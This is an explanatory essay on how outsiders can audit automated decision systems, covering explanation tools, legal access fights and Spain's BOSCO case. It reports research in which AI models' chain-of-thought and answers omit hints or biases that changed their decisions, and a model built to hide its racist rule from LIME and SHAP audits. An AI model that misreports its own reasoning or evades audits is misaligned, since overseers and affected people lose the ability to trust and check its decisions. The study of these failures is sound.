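Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest owner could hide a model's racism from LIME and SHAP. They built a model that rated defendants in the COMPAS records as high-risk if they were African American and used no other information. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person's, so the team trained a detector to tell the artificial records from real ones. The finished system applied the racist rule to real defendants and a harmless rule, based on a made-up irrelevant factor, to everything else. Slack and colleagues report that the explanations did not flag race as important for any of the defendants they tested. Someone who compared realistic records that differed only in race would have had a good chance of detecting the racist rule.

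An owner can get a similar effect without rigging the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model the same and changed only how they presented the data to SHAP. In one person's explanation, age was the most important factor, with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into twelve ranges, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Analysts routinely group ages and merge small categories for ordinary reasons, so the owner may not have intended to mislead anyone, and an outsider would have trouble proving it if they had.

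Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which Bob rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob's stated policy is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, so he should have given her the second one.

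A more careful Bob could choose his policy for selecting explanations after seeing the options. Hinns and colleagues list five valid counterfactuals for another female applicant. Under a policy of changing the fewest facts, the best one changes her income and gender. Under a policy of making the smallest total change on a standard scale, the best one changes her income, job contract and age, but not her gender. Both policies are defensible. The researchers found that auditors could rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations also varied so much. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance and making it reproducible. A non-expert reviewer can also choose a particular counterfactual, such as the same application from a man, and ask the owner to run it.

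### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many general-purpose models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It is in plain language and often looks like exactly what a lay reader would want. (A company may show users only a summary of it, or only the answer.)

Researchers usually test the chain of thought by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C," when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and an honest account should mention it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such hints considerably more often than other models. The rates were still low in a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned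 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answers and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39 percent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 percent of these, ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged hints most often when they involved breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key (79 percent), and least often when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before (36 percent).

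These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent here against 39 percent in the earlier work, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement explain much of the gap. A second way of scoring the same responses raised the overall figure from 70 to 83 percent. So the numbers don't show that models have become more honest since 2025.

By a simple keyword count, about 88 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 percent of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so a user who saw only its answers would not learn about the hint.

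Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested answers from newer models. The user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure, and the researchers told the model to end its response by stating what it had relied on. They also asked each question four times without the suggestion, to check how the model would have answered anyway. Nine of eleven frontier models credited the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10 percent and GPT-6.1-sol in 17 percent. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent, but it also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of the cases where it had made no difference, so a user could learn very little from its statements.

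The suggestions seldom swayed the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 had 126 such cases, against 897 for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues trained four small models on examples that correctly stated whether the suggestion had mattered. The models' own statements were then right 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not lead it to do so in its answers.

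Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models screen job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. They changed one attribute at a time and looked for those that affected the decision but were rarely cited in the models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It reasoned in the rejection that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and in the approval that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. Several models also favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names in hiring, by roughly three to five percentage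 points, usually without saying so.

How information reaches the model also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's leanings, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as one that looks up emails or notes. All 15 models were less likely to write in their reasoning that they had decided to suit the user when the evidence came through a tool. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. A benefits chatbot that looks up a claimant's file would receive information in much the same way.

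A model can also do work that doesn't appear in the text it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text to process before they answered. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5's score on arithmetic problems rose from 46 to 57 percent, so the model must have done useful work that no reader could see.

A chain of thought can still be a good lead. If the reasoning cites an applicant's religion, a reporter has something specific to test, but if it doesn't, the reporter has learned little. In most of these experiments, researchers detected the influence by changing one thing in the prompt and comparing the decisions. They used the model's explanation only to see what it left out.

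### What explanations do for lay readers

An explanation should help people predict what a system will do and notice when it is wrong. But according to Krishna and colleagues, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in experiments that even supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

*Information that matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2025) reviews several later studies with lay users. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved people's comprehension of a student-admissions model. In 2022, Bove and colleagues found that interactive explanations for car insurance had the opposite effect. Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred charts to text but had difficulty reading the charts correctly, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one. In a large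 survey by Bertrand and colleagues, SHAP explanations of an automated financial adviser neither improved understanding nor helped people decide how far to trust it. The results seem to depend heavily on the setting, so a system's owner should test its explanations on the people who receive them before claiming that they work.

Schmude and colleagues also ran a study with 24 people, including job seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Each heard about either an Austrian algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment or a wristband that monitors older people. They could question a researcher for half an hour before voting on whether to adopt the system. Afterwards, nine people were more confident in their decision, but only four thought they understood the system better, and six thought they understood it less well.

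The study was small and relied on people's own ratings, which are hard to interpret. One participant justified a high rating by mentioning late-night programmes about AI. Another participant's rating fell, which may well have been progress, given the reason: "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." The gap between confidence and understanding is more worrying, because a person who feels sure of a decision has less reason to keep asking questions.

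Nearly half of the participants' questions concerned technical matters such as inputs and error rates, but many of these came up only after the researchers handed out a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers. Unprompted, people often asked what the system was for, how it would fit into existing work, and whether it would handle their own case properly. A counsellor asked whether there would still be room for conversation with job seekers, some of whom open up only at the third or fourth meeting. Others asked how to correct a mistake and whether they could appeal. Participants who thought a system was risky asked more about the intentions behind it, while those who thought it was safe asked more about how it worked.

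A ranked list of factors answers few of these questions. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, point out that people need information to decide whether to contest a decision at all, and then to have grounds for doing so. For Ana, the deadline for an appeal and the evidence the office will accept may be worth more than any Shapley value. (Whether the law entitles her to an explanation is a separate matter.)

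### Rules that people can state but not make sense of

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separate two complaints that are easy to confuse. A rule is inscrutable if it is too complex for anyone to state in a form a person could follow. A rule is nonintuitive if people can state it but can't see why it should hold.

Suppose the benefits office adds two points to any claim filed between midnight and 5 a.m. Ana can understand this rule in seconds, and SHAP would report the two points accurately, but she wouldn't know what the time has to do with fraud. Perhaps a gang once filed false claims at night, or perhaps tired shift workers made more mistakes when filing at night and the office recorded those mistakes as fraud. Ana can't tell which from the model, because the answer depends on how the office collected and labelled its old claims.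 Similarly, the doctors who read the pneumonia model needed to know about intensive care to make sense of its scores for asthma patients.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices, much as Kroll does.

A familiar reason can be more dangerous than a strange rule, because readers justify it themselves instead of questioning it. Lenders do care about debt-to-income ratios, so an applicant who read Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning would probably have found it sensible and would have had no reason to ask about religion.

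## How do secrecy law, contracts and platform rules keep outsiders out?

Ana could check the explanation in her letter by having someone run her claim again with one fact changed. That takes either a copy of the model or the office's cooperation. If the office bought the model from a vendor, it may reply that the model is a trade secret it has no right to share.

### What owners may keep secret

Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration. Under the EU definition, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), people who normally deal with that kind of information must not know it or be able to get it easily. The information must also have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law is similar. Source code, training data, weights and internal test results can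 all qualify.

Trade secret protection ends when the secret becomes public, so a vendor that gives its code to one defendant without conditions could lose that protection permanently. Judges usually deal with this by issuing a protective order, which lets a few people see the material and forbids them to pass it on. This may be enough for a defence lawyer and an expert, but it is little use to a reporter, who wants to publish.

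Owners have some good reasons for secrecy. A rival with the weights of a model could offer the same product without paying to train it. Details of a chatbot's safeguards help people who want to get around them. Training data and logs contain other people's records, and OpenAI cited its users' privacy when newspapers asked for chat logs in a copyright suit. Disclosing a system's rules can also help people game it. If Ana's office announced that two missing documents trigger an investigation, a fraudster would leave out only one.

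These reasons don't cover everything that owners withhold. The argument that disclosure helps people game the system is strong when they can fake the facts it uses, but weak for facts such as age or past convictions. Knowing the overall error rate would hardly help a fraudster. Most of the reasons are objections to publication, not to letting a judge or an expert under a protective order examine the system.

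### Proving a need for evidence before seeing it

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes, mostly in the US, in which people asked courts for that kind of access. The disputes include cases over software that scores teachers, defendants, tenants and job applicants, as well as copyright suits against AI companies. The systems' owners tended to argue that the other side had not shown it needed the material, and that secrecy, privacy or cost ruled out disclosure anyway.

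The combination means that people need evidence from a model before they can get access to it. Suppose Ana's lawyer asks for the model to show that it penalises people for moving house. The vendor answers that she has no evidence of any such penalty, but that evidence is in the model. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification that nobody could give without it. In US civil cases the problem usually arises during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material, and many cases stall or settle there.

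The study lists seven things that owners typically have and challengers lack: the model, data, documentation, logs of the system in use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools for running tests). Lawyers mostly argue about the first few, but the others can also decide a case. In a Michigan suit over automated accusations of benefit fraud, the judge barred testimony from the claimants' expert, Christian Sandvig, because they had not filed the required report. In the newspapers' suit against OpenAI, the company let the plaintiffs search its training data only on machines it had set up. After more than 150 hours of work, the plaintiffs lost their programs and search results on one of the machines. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed how the plaintiffs had used the machine. The company later recovered much of the data, but not the file names and folders that made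 it usable.

### Chubbs and Pickett

The clearest evidence of the circle comes from TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. It calculates a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly a sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors have used its results in many criminal cases, and defendants have asked for the source code so they can check it for errors.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, but an appeals court threw the order out. The defence expert had described how the program works, citing published articles and patents, and the court reasoned that someone who understood the method so well had less need of the code. This reasoning puts experts in a bind, because they must know enough to explain what they would look for in the code, but showing that knowledge weakens their case for seeing it.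 The court also relied on validation studies and testimony that came largely from Mark Perlin, who developed the program and had a financial interest in it.

A New Jersey appeals court decided the opposite in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and that his company or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. The version used in Pickett's case was newer than all of these studies. The company had offered to let the defence read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance and take notes by hand, with an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms would make a real review impossible, and ordered the code disclosed under a protective order.

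The defence in *Pickett* also had evidence from another program. In 2016, a federal judge had ordered the release of the code for FST, a similar DNA tool. Reviewers found that FST left out some parts of the DNA, which could exaggerate the evidence of guilt. Nobody could have learned of this omission from the published method. The defence could therefore show what kind of error a code review might find, but only because another court had ordered the release of FST's code.

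Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele cases in which the parties fought over access to the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. They refused under several legal standards for scientific evidence, including one that lists whether a method can be tested as a criterion. The three successful requests were in some of the more recent cases, and in all three the defence pointed to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software, so courts may be growing more willing to order disclosure.

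The count covers one product in criminal cases, and it doesn't show how often courts refuse access to AI systems in general. Programmers also wrote TrueAllele's method by hand, so its source code reveals more than a learned model's would.

### What Loomis allowed

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, among other factors, in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was secret.

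In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could see his scores and check the facts that went into them, and that studies elsewhere had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. Judges may therefore consider a COMPAS score without anyone disclosing how the company weighs the factors, though they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The court also required every score to come with a written warning that the company keeps the weighting secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

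Being able to check the inputs is worth something, since a clerk may have entered the wrong number of arrests. But Loomis could not find out how much a wrong entry would matter, or whether his score reflected his own conduct or his resemblance to a group. The warning tells a judge to be careful without giving any indication of how wrong the score might be. (Whether COMPAS treats Black and white defendants fairly is a separate, statistical dispute.)

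### Can one kind of access replace another?

Cen and colleagues think courts could avoid many of these fights, because most kinds of access are "functionally exchangeable". A company that won't release its weights could instead provide documents and computing power and let the other side send queries. In their example, a rejected applicant who suspects a hiring tool of discrimination doesn't need its code. She could submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect, and compare the results for a sample of real applicants. This seems right, and researchers used the same approach to find undisclosed biases in chatbots' loan and hiring decisions.

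Houston's school district used secret software called EVAAS, which scored teachers by their students' test results, to help decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw some of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce a single score. The software calculated all the scores together, so checking one teacher's score required data about every other teacher's students. The expert lacked that data, and more code would not have made up for it. In a 2017 settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The judge had suggested that kind of solution, which restricted the use of the software without exposing its trade secrets.

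The other case is a suit by job applicants against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. The applicants want records of who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced. Workday offered training data for one of its models instead. That data may show what the model learned from, but not whether it rejected older or Black applicants more often. Workday says the applicants' records belong to its customers. The plaintiffs then asked the customers, who sent them back to Workday, which has the records on its servers.

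Sometimes the records an outsider needs no longer exist. Canada's immigration department used a spreadsheet tool, Chinook, to present visa applications to officers, and deleted the spreadsheets every day. When a refused applicant went to court to find out whether the layout had influenced the officer, the spreadsheets were already gone. The judge remarked that daily deletion might not be best practice but did not order the department to stop.

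So whether a substitute works depends on the question. Someone who wants to know if changing a name changes the result can query the system instead of examining its weights, but queries can't replace internal emails for finding out whether the company knew. Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges that accepts a substitute only if it is as useful for proving the claim.

The test first asks whether the challenger could already prove the claim, or would fail even with everything the owner has. In either case, the request ends there. Otherwise the judge compares two ratios:

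benefit of the requested access ÷ risk of the requested access ≥ benefit of the minimum access ÷ risk of the minimum access

The minimum is whatever the challenger needs to reproduce the alleged problem. The benefit is roughly what the challenger would have to spend to get the same access another way. The risk is the owner's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, query access to a hiring tool is worth $300,000 to a job applicant and exposes the vendor to an expected loss of $30,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 10. Access to the model's weights is worth $4 million to her, but carries a 5 percent chance of leaking a secret worth $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million. That ratio is 4, so the applicant gets query access but not the weights. If a request passes, the owner may still propose a safer alternative.

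The test is attractive because everyone with a valid claim would get at least the minimum. But the vendor is the one who knows what its secret is worth and how easily it might leak, and a judge who can't check those figures faces a similar circular problem. The test is only a proposal, and no court has to apply it.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the EU, people affected by an automated decision can ask for an explanation without suing first. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

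The firm had told her, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, although the firm had assessed her as not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling decided that the firm had done enough. In February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what information the firm had to give her.

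The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. However complex the system is, the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far changes in her data would have changed the result.

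This is a counterfactual explanation, and its weakness is that a firm can choose a convenient one. The Court's standard does more to help people understand an explanation than to help them check whether it is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive enough to verify what she was told: the formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

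The ruling is stronger on trade secrets. An owner who thinks an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally ruled out access when it would endanger a trade secret. The person asking doesn't have to guess what is in the material, because the official who decides has seen it.

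The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The right belongs to the person whose data the system processed, so a reporter can't demand an explanation of somebody else's score but can work with people who ask for their own. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA campaign collected credit reports that volunteers had requested from Schufa, and journalists analysed them.

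Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a system. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in employment, education and essential services. If a person thinks that a decision based on the system's output harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if an official makes the final decision, so Ana could use it if someone at the office had approved her refusal after looking at the score.

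It is less clear when she could use Article 86, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer, the AI Omnibus, postponed the obligations for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amendment did not change the Act's general starting date, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's summary. Lawyers could argue for either date, because Article 86 is separate from the technical obligations for high-risk systems but applies only to those systems. It would be safer to rely on the GDPR until December 2027.

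### Testing without permission

A reporter who can't get documents can still test a product that anyone can use. Trade secret law generally permits this. The EU's trade secrets directive, for example, allows people to learn a secret by observing or testing a product, unless they have a legal duty not to. Companies try to create such a duty through their terms of service, which commonly forbid automated data collection, fake accounts, reverse engineering and attempts to get around safeguards. A serious test often involves at least one of these.

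A company's quickest sanction against an outside tester is to close the tester's account, which it can do without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. Facebook said the researchers' browser extension collected data in breach of its terms. Around the end of 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist with no training in machine learning, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. His tests required an account but no technical training. Midjourney banned him after he published his first results, and again after he opened a new account.

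Testers worry more about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, because it makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access. Christian Sandvig, the expert whom the Michigan judge later excluded, was one of several researchers who sued the government over this. They wanted to use fictitious profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington found that breaking a site's terms would not in itself be a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to use a computer system don't commit this crime by using it for a forbidden purpose.

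Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy is about finding security flaws, so it is a poor fit for testing whether a chatbot gives women worse salary advice. It also doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2022, an appeals court thought that hiQ, a firm that copied public LinkedIn profiles, probably hadn't violated the act by doing so, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn.

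Journalists have no exemption from the act. The US Constitution strongly protects what they publish but gives much less protection to how they get it. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that newspapers could be liable for breaking a promise of confidentiality, because ordinary laws apply to the press too. Terms of service are also promises, so a newsroom that breaks them could be liable as well. The damages may be small, but a newsroom without a legal department may drop a story at the first threatening letter. In the EU, the trade secrets directive has an exception for freedom of expression and the media, which can protect a reporter who publishes a leaked secret but doesn't entitle anyone to be given one.

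A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testing that follows certain rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook in 2018 to add one to its terms for journalists and researchers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies decide who gets access, or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. A reporter needs both, since a promise not to sue doesn't reopen an account. Even if a university decides who gets access, it may be just as unsure as a company about how to handle a newspaper's application.

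### Platform data after CrowdTangle

Journalists used to be able to get data directly from social media platforms, which was better than a safe harbour. CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, let newsrooms and academics search and download posts from large public pages and groups on Facebook and from public accounts on Instagram. It showed which posts were getting the most reactions and required no coding. Meta closed it in August 2024. Twitter, now X, had already ended free access to its data in 2023. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of access at $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 for a million.

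*Letter from the Editor* (Gonçalves, 2026) introduces a set of essays on what has replaced this access. CrowdTangle's successor is the Meta Content Library, which is open to researchers at academic and non-profit institutions but not to most commercial newsrooms. Axel Bruns and Laura Vodden describe it as a "clean room", a closed environment run for Meta where researchers analyse the data with Python or R programs and can take out little more than summary results. On the first of each month, the newer version deletes the data they have retrieved, which makes it hard to follow a topic over time. Bruns and Vodden accept that platforms have valid concerns about what happens to data after researchers download it, but think platforms have overstated these concerns, since harm from researchers sharing data has been exceptionally rare. They think Meta and Twitter used the Cambridge Analytica scandal,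 in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, as an excuse to restrict access.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40(12), the platforms themselves decide which researchers qualify for access to data already public, such as politicians' posts. For non-public data, such as what teenagers saw in their feeds, researchers apply under Article 40(4) to a national regulator, often the Irish one because many platforms have their European headquarters there. Once the regulator approves a request, the platform can propose changes but can't simply refuse. In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

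Being a journalist doesn't qualify someone for access under either provision. Applicants for non-public data must prove that they belong to a research organisation, for instance with an employment contract. This excludes nearly all reporters. The looser rule on public data covers researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom therefore has a reasonable case, but one at a commercial newspaper has a weak one. In either case, the platform that may be the subject of the story decides first whether to grant access.

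Even academics have had trouble getting data from platforms. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers, and found that most of those who had applied to a platform had been turned down or were still waiting for an answer. Their respondents were volunteers, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. The platforms' own figures suggest some improvement since. Ulrike Klinger, Jakob Ohme and LK Seiling, in one of the essays that Gonçalves introduces, report that TikTok accepted 34 percent of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76 percent in the first half of 2025, while YouTube went from 33 to 61 percent. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

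For most reporters, the practical way to get data is to work with a university team that can apply for it. The team will need a research question about systemic risks, secure storage and funding already in place, and a request for non-public data is likely to take several months. That may be fast enough for a long investigation of how a platform treats teenagers, but it is too slow for a story about what is spreading in the last week before an election, which CrowdTangle was good for.

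## What is learned when a government has to open its system?

Most democracies have a freedom-of-information law, which lets anyone request documents a public body holds and requires the body to give a legal reason if it refuses. Reporters can use these laws against public agencies but not against companies such as Meta or TikTok. The person asking doesn't need to work at a university or be contesting a decision about themselves. But legislators wrote these laws mostly with memos and contracts in mind, and agencies have often disputed how far the laws cover software. One such dispute, involving a small Spanish newsroom, lasted seven years.

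### How Civio came to suspect BOSCO

Since 2009 Spain has given some households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. After a court ruling in 2016 the government tightened the conditions, and everyone who already had the discount had to apply again by the end of 2018. Electricity suppliers check the applications with government software called BOSCO, which is connected to tax and social security databases. The software determines whether the applicant qualifies, and its answer doesn't include reasons.

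*The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, reports that about 2.4 million people had the discount under the old scheme and that BOSCO approved close to 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. The rules had become stricter and many people may never have reapplied, so the drop doesn't show that the software was faulty.

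The complaints revealed more. Several people whom BOSCO had rejected contacted Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid that specialises in public data. One was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. According to FSFE, BOSCO automatically rejected her, although as a widowed pensioner she was entitled to the discount even if she earned too much to pass the means test.

A small programming mistake can cause this kind of refusal. Suppose the law grants the discount to anyone who has a low income or belongs to a protected group. If the program checks income first and refuses anyone whose income is too high, it has turned "or" into "and". Everyone in the protected group with a higher income will be wrongly refused without knowing why.

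Civio also worked through the rules itself to build an app that told people whether they qualified. According to *Civio*, a profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the team needed three months to understand the regulations. People have used the app more than 1.5 million times since 2019, and one charity set up a call centre around it that helped 17,000 people apply. The app was in effect an independent version of BOSCO's rules, so a rejected applicant could compare the two answers. Reporters can build such a version whenever a program is supposed to apply a published law, but not when a model has learned its own rules from data.

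### Why the government refused

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy to release BOSCO's documentation and source code. The ministry didn't answer, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which handles disputed information requests. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification, the test results and any other documents that explained how BOSCO worked. The council refused access to the code on intellectual property grounds.

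The partial victory was valuable because the ministry produced a functional analysis (a description of what the program should do) and a set of use cases, both of which Civio has published. In the same year, according to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the newsroom, without seeing any of the code, revealed significant errors that stopped eligible people from getting the discount. It wanted to see the code so that it could check for more errors.

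Civio went to court and lost in December 2021, then lost again on appeal in April 2024. The Supreme Court reversed these decisions in 2025, and its judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), sets out the lower courts' reasons. The appeal court held that copyright protects a government's programs like anyone else's, and that this alone was enough to refuse Civio's request. It also accepted that publication would be dangerous.

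The evidence that releasing the code would be dangerous came mainly from a senior IT official at the industry ministry, whose unit ran BOSCO. He argued that an attacker could study the code, find an unknown flaw and exploit it undetected. The attacker might then read or change applicants' records, which include income, disabilities and whether someone is a victim of gender violence. He also thought an attacker might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An expert from the National Cryptologic Centre added that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

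The risk to personal records deserved a serious answer, but the argument would apply to almost any software that a government runs. The main witness also worked for the organisation that wanted to keep the code secret, much as the developer of TrueAllele supplied most of the evidence for his own DNA software. The appeal court remarked that Civio could have brought its own technical evidence to rebut him. It then ordered Civio to pay costs, up to a limit, and a smaller organisation might have given up at that point.

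The government's lawyer also argued that BOSCO is only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that the law determines whether a refusal is lawful, whatever the software did. A judge can therefore, he argued, correct a wrong refusal without looking at the code. This is true for people who appeal. But BOSCO doesn't give reasons for its refusals that people could contest, and a discount on an electricity bill is rarely worth a lawsuit.

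### What the Supreme Court decided

After the case reached the Supreme Court, the transparency council withdrew from it and left the government to defend the refusal. At the July 2025 hearing, Civio proposed that if the judges wouldn't release the whole program, they could release just the part that makes the decision, so that someone could check it against the conditions in the law. In September the court granted Civio's main request and ordered the government to provide the source code.

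Civio (2025) summarises the judges' reasoning. It mattered to them that BOSCO's decisions are automatic, instead of advice to an official, and come without reasons. They also pointed to a "multiplier effect", meaning that an error in the program can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, not just the one harmed when an official misreads a form. No independent authority was checking that such programs worked, which made public scrutiny more important.

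On intellectual property, the court found that the government had claimed a risk of harm without explaining what the harm would be. Copyright also counts for less when the state owns the program and doesn't sell it. On security, the court held that the lower courts had taken the experts' assertions at face value. If publishing code were always a security breach, the government could refuse every request for it. The judges accepted that disclosure can carry risks, but thought that developers can usually foresee them and design for them. Outside readers may also find flaws that the developers missed. The court cited Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app, as an example.

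BOSCO's code contains rules, while the applicants' data are in separate databases, so Civio could study the rules without seeing anyone's income. This answered much of the worry about privacy. Rules and data are easier to separate in a hand-written program than in some learned models, which can reproduce parts of their training data.

The judges rejected general and absolute refusals but still require a weighing of interests in each case, so the judgment is narrower than Civio's description of it as applying to every public algorithm that affects citizens. An agency could still win if it identifies a specific vulnerability, and perhaps if it bought its software from a company, because the court relied partly on the state's ownership of BOSCO. The ruling also binds only Spanish authorities. FSFE notes that a French law of 2016 includes source code among the official documents that people can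 request, although French courts have sometimes blocked access since. In the Netherlands, a volunteer failed to get the code of an app that only shows parliamentary debates.

### Waiting for the code

Civio's *Management Report 2025* records that the newsroom still didn't have the code at the end of that year. Civio made getting the government to comply one of its aims for 2026. Its page on the case has the functional analysis, the use cases and the court papers to download, but not the program. The publicly known errors are therefore still the ones Civio found in 2019. The judgment has set a precedent, but so far it has led to no new findings about BOSCO.

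The delay fits a pattern. Civio counted more than a thousand cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which Spanish authorities failed to follow a transparency body's decision, 324 of them in central government. Eva Belmonte, Civio's co-director, told GIJN that a request can take a year and the trial another four, by which time the information may no longer matter. Civio continues with such cases mainly to set precedents.

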